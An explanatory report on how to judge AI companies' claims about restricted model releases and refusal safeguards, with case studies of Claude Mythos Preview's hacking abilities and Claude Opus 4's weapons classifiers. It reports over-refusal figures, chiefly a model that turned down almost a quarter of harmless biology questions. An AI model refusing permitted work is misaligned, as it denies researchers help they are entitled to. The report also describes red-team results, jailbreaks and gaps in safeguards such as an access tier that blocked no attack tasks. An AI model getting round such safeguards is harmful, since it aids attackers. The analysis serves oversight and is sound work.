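# Evaluating claims of restricted release and refusal safeguards for frontier AI models

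## What a restricted release and a refusal safeguard promise

In a restricted release, an AI company makes a model, or some of its capabilities, available only to selected users. Companies mostly do this with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. They usually justify the restriction by citing a dangerous capability, meaning one that could help someone cause severe harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Companies release other models to everyone with the assurance that they refuse dangerous requests. They often combine the two approaches, giving the public a version that refuses and giving vetted users, such as security engineers or virologists, a version with fewer safeguards through a trusted access scheme.

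Outsiders can rarely check either assurance directly. They don't have access to the withheld model, and they see only what the released model's safeguards let through. But they can ask which of an announcement's claims the published evidence supports.

### The layers between a capability and a user

A language model learns about viruses and software flaws during training, along with everything else. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be the cleanest remedy, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, reports that this remains technically elusive and may also damage useful abilities. So companies mostly leave the capability in the model and limit access to it.

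A developer can restrict access to a model by requiring proof of identity to open an account, or by limiting the model to vetted groups and uses. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests. Many developers add classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which one classifier screens each request before it reaches the model, and another examines the request and answer together before anything reaches the user.

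Both classifiers log what they block. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests is suspended and then permanently banned, and in the worst cases a human reviewer informs the authorities. Identity checks matter here too, because without them a banned user could open a new account within minutes. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should block, and uses the reports to retrain the model and classifiers.

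Monitoring depends on records, and companies do not keep them for long. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of the controls that model providers offer, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with a zero-retention option for customers. Google's documentation for its cloud service Vertex AI lists a standard period of 90 days, and 60 days for a special tier that covers Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable where their capabilities could be used for attack as well as defence. If misuse is discovered six months later, investigators may have few records to examine.

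All these barriers stand between a user and a model running on the company's own computers. They don't protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of that file can run the model without a classifier or an account that the company could ban. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that further training on a small dataset can also break the model's refusals, and that even a gated model can leak.

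Any account of a restricted release should therefore cover protection against theft, but the evidence for that protection is often thin or missing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a five-step guide for developers, leaves protection against theft out of scope. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy zero on proof that its containment measures would be sufficient, although the policy described "extreme isolation of weight storage" and access controls.

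No single layer is reliable. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes all current techniques as flawed and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. If refusal training and a classifier each stop nine attacks in ten, together they stop 99 in 100 only if they fail independently, but a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other.

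### Four claims in one sentence

The statement "We restricted this model because it is dangerous" contains four claims that each need their own evidence. The first is about capability (the model can do certain harmful things), the second about access (only certain people can use it), the third about safeguards (misuse will fail or take great effort), and the fourth about the risk that remains with these measures in place.

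Developers support the capability claim with tests in hacking or biology, ideally on a "railfree" version of the model, which has no safeguards in the tested area. According to Shah and colleagues, these tests show only whether a model needs protection. Testing whether the protection is sufficient requires red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards.

Low scores deserve more suspicion than high ones, because a badly run test understates a model's ability. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique from mid-2025, reports that a Meta model's score on one set of cyber tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers reran them with better methods. A Google DeepMind model's score on the company's only test of AI research skill rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company gave the model several attempts instead of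 one.

A model can score highly on a test without giving people much help with the real task. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of novices doing virology-related laboratory work, which Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) summarise in *BioTIER*. Help from mid-2025 models brought no statistically significant overall gain, but so many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed one. There were signs that the models helped with individual steps. The user's expertise also matters, but company thresholds often don't make clear whether they concern a novice or an expert. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises the industry's safety policies generally for this.

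A short customer list proves little about a model's danger, because a company might also limit access when it is short of computing power or wants to court large clients. Even if the model is dangerous, that doesn't show that the company chose its customers well. Marshall and colleagues describe some of the difficulties of vetting users in biology: people share credentials, institutions differ in how closely they supervise their staff, and checking someone's identity doesn't reveal their intent.

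Evaluating the safeguard claim requires measuring how much effort a capable attacker needs to get past the safeguards in the version of the product the claim covers. Red-teaming the public version provides no evidence about the trusted access version, because the company has deliberately removed some safeguards from the latter.

The claim about remaining risk is the hardest to support. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out the traditional distinction between inherent risk, before any protection, and residual risk, after it. To estimate residual risk from a red-team result, an assessor also has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would persist, what other obstacles they would meet and how much harm a successful attempt would do. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but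 concede that relating this to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues try to relate the two in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much further a model takes a would-be attacker than the tools already available. Clymer and colleagues express it as a difference between two estimates of expected harm:

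uplift = risk with the safeguarded model deployed − risk without it

Measured uplift depends heavily on what the AI's help is compared with. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) compared it with "existing tools such as internet search". Amazon's policy refers to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models. Microsoft's policy explicitly includes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in the comparison.

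*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred in some way to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to lower their protections if another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable protections.

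This is reasonable, since strict protection on one model achieves little if an equally capable one is open to all. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and they warn that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose an amateur group has one chance in 1,000 of carrying out some attack with the tools of 2023, and each of five successive models adds another one in 1,000. Each model looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but the fifth leaves the group six times as likely to succeed as it was in 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which comparison they make.

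The newer baseline is harder for a restricted release to meet. If a freely downloadable model can do nearly as much, withholding the better model prevents little harm, and the claim that it is exceptionally dangerous is weaker.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

The share of dangerous requests that a model refuses is easy to measure but also easy to misread. For BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 398 requests that a public model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. The researchers put each request to each of 52 models ten times. Refusal rates for the risky requests ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

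That is a good comparison of policies towards people who simply ask. Marshall and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, longer conversations or languages other than English, or grade whether an answer would help anyone. A determined attacker will keep trying after a refusal. If a model refused 95% of attempts and every attempt were independent, someone who made 20 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and account bans are meant to limit their number, but attackers also learn from failure. The average refusal rate also does not predict how a model will respond to a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. A model that refuses all 398 plain questions might answer all of them once an attacker applies such a technique.

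Averages also hide how risky answers cluster by theme. One theme accounted for 42 to 45% of the risky answers from the four strictest models. The figures also go out of date quickly. When SecureBio repeated the test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8's held steady. Gemini's blocking had moved from the model to the service around it, so its production safeguards, the full set of protections that ordinary users meet, had changed under the same model name.

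An attacker can also use a different model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky requests, though how much that matters depends on how good its answers were.

A product that refused every question about viruses would score 100% on the risky ones but be useless to a vaccine researcher. BioTIER includes 144 harmless questions to detect this kind of over-refusal. Most models answered more than 98% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the best at refusing risky requests, also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, mostly those close to the boundary. Even a low rate of these false positives matters when attackers are rare. If one in 100,000 biology requests is malicious, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one it could catch. In cybersecurity, the person refused may be trying to repair the flaw. Trusted access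 is meant to reduce this problem, but it again depends on how well users are vetted.

### Secrecy and suspicion

Companies have legitimate reasons to publish less than outsiders want. A precise account of where a classifier fails would help attackers, and the questions and answers in a weapons test can themselves be hazardous. Even SecureBio, which has no model to sell, does not name its weakest theme and releases data only on request. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that people can use even ordinary query access to reverse-engineer features of a model, extract its training data or train an imitation.

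The information an evaluator needs to judge risk can be the same information a company wants to keep secret. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings described arguments and redactions over such information, which a company regarded as intellectual property. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

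Outsiders also notice that a warning about a product's power advertises the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings help to sell shares even if the risks are real. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), linked that autumn's warnings to the companies' planned stock-market listings and to their wish to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that few people trust even the safety advocates who used to work in the industry. A company's word adds little to the evidence when the company has a motive to exaggerate, though that motive does not make its claims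 false.

### Questions to put to an announcement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. The same questions will therefore get full answers for some developers and almost none for others.

1. What is the company withholding, and compared with what? It may hold back a whole model, one capability or a version with fewer safeguards. The comparison may be with its own last model, with the best public one or with an internet search.

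2. Who gets access, and how does the company check them? A list of well-known partners is one kind of answer. A description of identity checks, logging and grounds for removal is another, and more useful for judging whether access could pass to someone else.

3. Which safeguards were on during the test? A result from a railfree variant concerns capability. A result from the released product concerns capability and safeguards together, and a failure there may come from either.

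4. Who tested, with what access, for how long, and with what freedom to publish? *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. Money belongs on that list. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, says itself that pooled or government funding would be better. The terms can be tight even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public, Goyal and colleagues write. The same authors' simulated audits suggest that the kind of access needed depends on the question.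 Access to a model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off false responses as the model's own, while estimates of bias depended more on the number of queries and on computing power.

5. What result would have counted against the claim? AI Lab Watch found that companies seldom specified one. OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on several biology tests, and OpenAI still placed it just short of its high-risk threshold without explaining which score would have put it over. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, before they gather evidence. The same discipline applies to a claim of danger. A company that holds a model back because of its test results should be able to name the results on which it would have released it.

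## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld from the public

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known early case of a company holding back a language model. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it warned that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. The company published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the full version, with 1.5 billion. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August, and the full model in November.

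Solaiman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down, which anyone could download from August. Two graduate students at Brown University had by then published their own copy of the full model. One would expect nine months without strong evidence of misuse if OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, but also if the delay had given others time to prepare.

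Anthropic's reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 concerned whether the model could break into software. This is easier to test in advance than OpenAI's worry about what people would do with convincing text.

### What Anthropic announced

Fortune (2026) revealed the model's existence in March, after a data leak. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI models could now outdo all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

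Finding a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, is a different skill from developing an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about the model's skill at developing exploits. The model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

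The model's safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), adds in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction. Anthropic made the release of models of this class conditional on better safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs, but it did not name a test for whether the safeguards were good enough.

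### How Anthropic measured the hacking ability

The technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access, then started Anthropic's coding agent, running on Mythos Preview, with a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed guesses and ran the program to check them. To spread the search, the researchers had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then assigned separate copies to different files, starting with the highest rated. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

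The team concentrated on memory errors, partly because an automated tool can confirm them almost perfectly, which makes invented findings unlikely. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, and the researchers concede that their checks for these are weaker.

The most prominent example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker full control of a server, with no human help after the first request. An outside company had already shown that Claude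 Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, could exploit the same flaw with human guidance.

Anthropic's critics and admirers both repeated a comparison from tests on the Firefox browser, in which Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway in 29 more. According to the system card, each of 250 trials started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and targeted the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. Almost every success used the same two flaws. When the researchers removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and in all it used four distinct flaws, against one for Opus 4.6. The result therefore shows a large gain in reliability against a target without its usual sandbox, but it does not show that the model had 181 ways into an ordinary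 user's browser.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the model on a harder target, Linux. They gave it a list of 100 known flaws, from which it picked 40 as potentially exploitable. It then tried to use these to gain full control of a machine, and more than half of its attempts succeeded. But after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it had not managed to exploit any flaw remotely. Outside testers whom the system card does not name also reported that it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

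Readers had to take most of the rest on trust, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are short fingerprints of files it promised to release later. Anyone can check a released file against its hash, so the company could not invent its evidence afterwards. But readers cannot tell from a hash what is in the file, and the researchers acknowledge that the files "could be empty".

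Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) covers a larger sample of 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but anyone using the 89% figure from April to estimate how many severe flaws the model had found would have overestimated.

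### Who got access, and on what terms

Project Glasswing, the restricted release, began with eleven outside launch partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The company promised to report publicly within 90 days and published its first results after about six weeks.

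Anthropic used classifiers to monitor partners' use of the model for three kinds of activity, ranging from clearly prohibited work, such as building computer worms, to routine vulnerability hunting. It chose not to block anything the classifiers flagged, to avoid obstructing defenders, so protection against misuse depended on choosing partners carefully and monitoring what they did.

In June the company added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each had to meet security requirements first, but does not list those requirements. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the least restricted of the three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program, a broader trusted access scheme.

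The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of the safeguards in the two lower tiers, using 50 simulated attack tasks and the newer Claude Opus 5.5. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 in the tier for defensive work and none in the tier for authorised attack testing, where the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Someone who got into that tier under false pretences would therefore face no technical obstacle on tasks like these.

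### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview with two kinds of exercise. In the first, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

The second kind is closer to a real attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, and AISI estimates this would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better. It failed on a second network,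 "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site, but the version that partners received later succeeded there in three of ten attempts.

These networks had no defenders and few defensive tools. AISI gave the model its initial access and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

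In June, the research group Epoch AI published the widest review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

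The review also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

The index is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to four sources: the ExploitGym and ExploitBench benchmarks, AISI's simulated networks, and a benchmark of attacks on cryptocurrency contracts. Anthropic built the cryptocurrency benchmark and, according to its May update, supported the development of ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Its involvement is no reason to dismiss the results, since the tasks use real vulnerabilities and the scoring rules are public, but it makes AISI's tests more valuable as a check.

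Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a leap in the ability to find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in computing credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

A proper comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget, and one of Anthropic's internal tests comes close. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. The two older models each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest steps, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control of the program, ten times, and the older models never did. Giving each model the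 same number of runs does not equalize spending, but the pattern fits Epoch AI's reading. The new model was perhaps twice as good at causing simple crashes, and it could build attacks that the others could not.

Attempts to get similar results from weaker models support the same conclusion. The start-up AISLE reported that some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among thousands of files, and neither is the same as writing an exploit. But if a cheap model can recognise flaws, both defenders and attackers can run many copies of it in parallel.

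The other useful case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. One heavily checked program can't represent all software, but this result suggests that older models could have found a good part of the flaws found in the spring.

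### The argument over the announcement

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its numbers. Epoch AI's evidence gives him some support on finding vulnerabilities, but not on exploits.

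In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, quotes another sceptic who did not doubt some of the results but asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and what part people had played. That was a fair question about the most frightening example, a web page that could take over the computer of anyone who visited it. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model found and combined the first pieces of its browser attacks by itself, but staff then worked with it to make them more severe. But Marcus also argues that it doesn't matter whether Mythos counts as human-level general intelligence, because a system can cause harm without it.

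The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, then looked for evidence outside Anthropic. He found OpenBSD's notice of the fix, dated 25 March, and traced the surrounding code back 27 years. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl who said that AI-written bug reports had recently changed from rubbish to real. The maintainers spoke before the launch, so many of the reports presumably came from publicly available models. Their comments support Willison's view that software faced a reckoning, but they are weaker evidence that Mythos Preview in particular had to stay private.

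Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was roughly what he would expect from larger models and the passage of time, but had crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became "quite scary". On that view, a model can be unsurprising and still worth restricting. The podcaster Rob Wiblin published an alarmed video days after the launch but was later undecided, putting himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

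### Computing power and publicity as explanations

Anthropic might also have restricted the model because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The high price suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and prices fell soon afterwards. According to Yellow's *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens*, the next version cost less than half as much in June, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 for input and $40 for output. A company with that shortage might well serve fifty customers first and widen access when it had a cheaper model.

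But a shortage doesn't explain the split in access that followed. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users, at the same input price. If capacity had been the only constraint, Anthropic would have had no reason to split access that way. A shortage may have contributed in April, when the evidence is less decisive because both the price and the safeguards changed before the public release.

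A publicity motive is harder to rule out, because a company seeking attention would make much the same announcement whether or not the danger was real. Fortune notes that the June release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock-market listing. Praise from partners doesn't settle the matter either, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners that also sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. The tests by AISI and Epoch AI are better evidence, and they support the claim of a real advance in exploit-writing, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

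### What the delay achieved

Anthropic withheld the model so that defenders could repair software before attackers had a similar tool. The browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with a false-positive rate that its team considered better than that of human testers.

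The totals are harder to interpret. The Hacker News reports that by October Anthropic was claiming at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July, and 5,500 more from its own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times greater. The figure counts verified flaws, whether or not they were fixed. Outsiders can't check it because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without reporting them to Anthropic's public ledger, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

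More evidence is available for open-source software. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked the ledger since Anthropic opened it in May. His counts appear in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table lists them alongside Anthropic's own figures, which come from its May update, a dashboard notice reproduced on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

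| Date in 2026 | All findings | Narrower count | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 sent to maintainers | 97 | Anthropic; Openwall |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,736 in the ledger | 202 | Garrity |
| Early November | 37,966 | 7,349 made public | 217 | VulnCheck |
| Late November | not given | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 | EconoTimes |

The share of flaws fixed depends heavily on the denominator. VulnCheck's 217 is 0.6% of everything the model had flagged, but maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, and in May at least, Anthropic had passed on only a small part of its findings. The late-November figures give about 12%. The number of fixes rose from 217 to 629 in a few weeks, much faster than the earlier pace of repairs, so the two figures are probably based on different counting methods. KIberblick compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's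 figures and judged part of it sound and part a misreading.

By any of these counts, most of the known flaws were still open more than seven months after the launch. Anthropic acknowledged in May that verifying and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Volunteer maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Poor reports add to the load. According to VulnCheck, the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. A repair also doesn't protect anyone until users install it, and in the meantime it shows attackers where the flaw was.

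VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, or defenders may have fixed the important ones in time. The count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the scarcity of reported misuse after GPT-2's release was ambiguous in the same way.

The restriction kept models of this class from the public for nine weeks, and the one then released had safeguards. The more important date is when attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Epoch AI's estimate is similar: if other developers kept to the earlier trend, they would match Mythos Preview around November 2026, with a plausible range from July 2026 to May 2027.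 The lead in finding flaws was probably shorter, given what AISLE and curl's maintainers reported, and the start-up's small models were already free to download.

All of this assumes that only the chosen organisations could use the model. Anthropic's May and June updates describe what partners found, but give no figures for suspicious use, shared accounts or withdrawn access. The March leak revealed that the model existed, but is not evidence that anyone obtained it. With about 200 organisations in the scheme by June, and classifiers that did not block requests, there is too little public information to show whether the limits worked.

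The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks, at least against weakly defended systems. It doesn't support the claim that the model improved as much at finding flaws. Withholding the model gave well-staffed companies such as Mozilla a useful head start of some months, but volunteer-run projects couldn't repair their software fast enough to benefit as much.

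## Claude Opus 4: filters against help with weapons

In May 2025, almost a year before it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public with new safeguards against helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it was adding the safeguards as a precaution because it could not "clearly rule out" that the model could help novices build such weapons.

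The safeguards belonged to AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy set out the protections required at each level of capability, and the company committed to pausing if it couldn't provide them in time. A model needs ASL-3 once it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside Opus 4, stayed at the lower ASL-2.

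### Why Anthropic could not rule out the danger

Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its decision. Anthropic's most direct evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had a variant of Opus 4 without guardrails scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

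In Anthropic's analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more added significant risk. Opus 4's measured ratio was below 2.8, but each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, and with groups that small the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to be conclusive. Every participant also made critical errors.

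Results on other tests were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 ability, and 0.72 on another. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which eight people followed basic protocols and those with an earlier Claude model did no better than those without it.

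These results support a claim that it is uncertain whether the model is dangerous, which is much easier to establish than a claim that it is dangerous. They also cover only biology. Anthropic did not test the model for chemical or nuclear risks itself. It relied on government partners for those tests and does not publish their nuclear results.

### What ASL-3 required

The deployment standard required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the standard's seven criteria. The company had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, red-team them, fix jailbreaks quickly and monitor the system. It also had to control any exemptions for trusted users and show that the model met the criteria on other companies' platforms.

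The red-teaming criterion required evidence that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent, seriously dangerous help. It did not specify a number of hours, level of access or pass mark. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the overall standard as a duty to put significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. The company acknowledged that stricter readings were possible, such as one that also covers unlikely paths.

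Anthropic therefore wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and judged that it had passed. Publishing the argument at least lets outsiders examine it, although Anthropic redacted the details of the threat models and the evidence about other companies' platforms from the public version.

A separate security standard covered theft of the model's weights. It included more than 100 new controls, and Anthropic listed some of them. One requires a second person to approve access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice. The standard did not cover state-backed attackers who target Anthropic specifically, and Anthropic published no results from tests of these controls.

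### How the classifiers work

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. An example about chemical weapons permits content explaining high-school chemistry and forbids content about purifying restricted chemicals. Listing permitted content keeps the classifiers from flagging everything on a subject. For Opus 4, Anthropic added a middle category for content that might be legitimate but was relevant to the threat.

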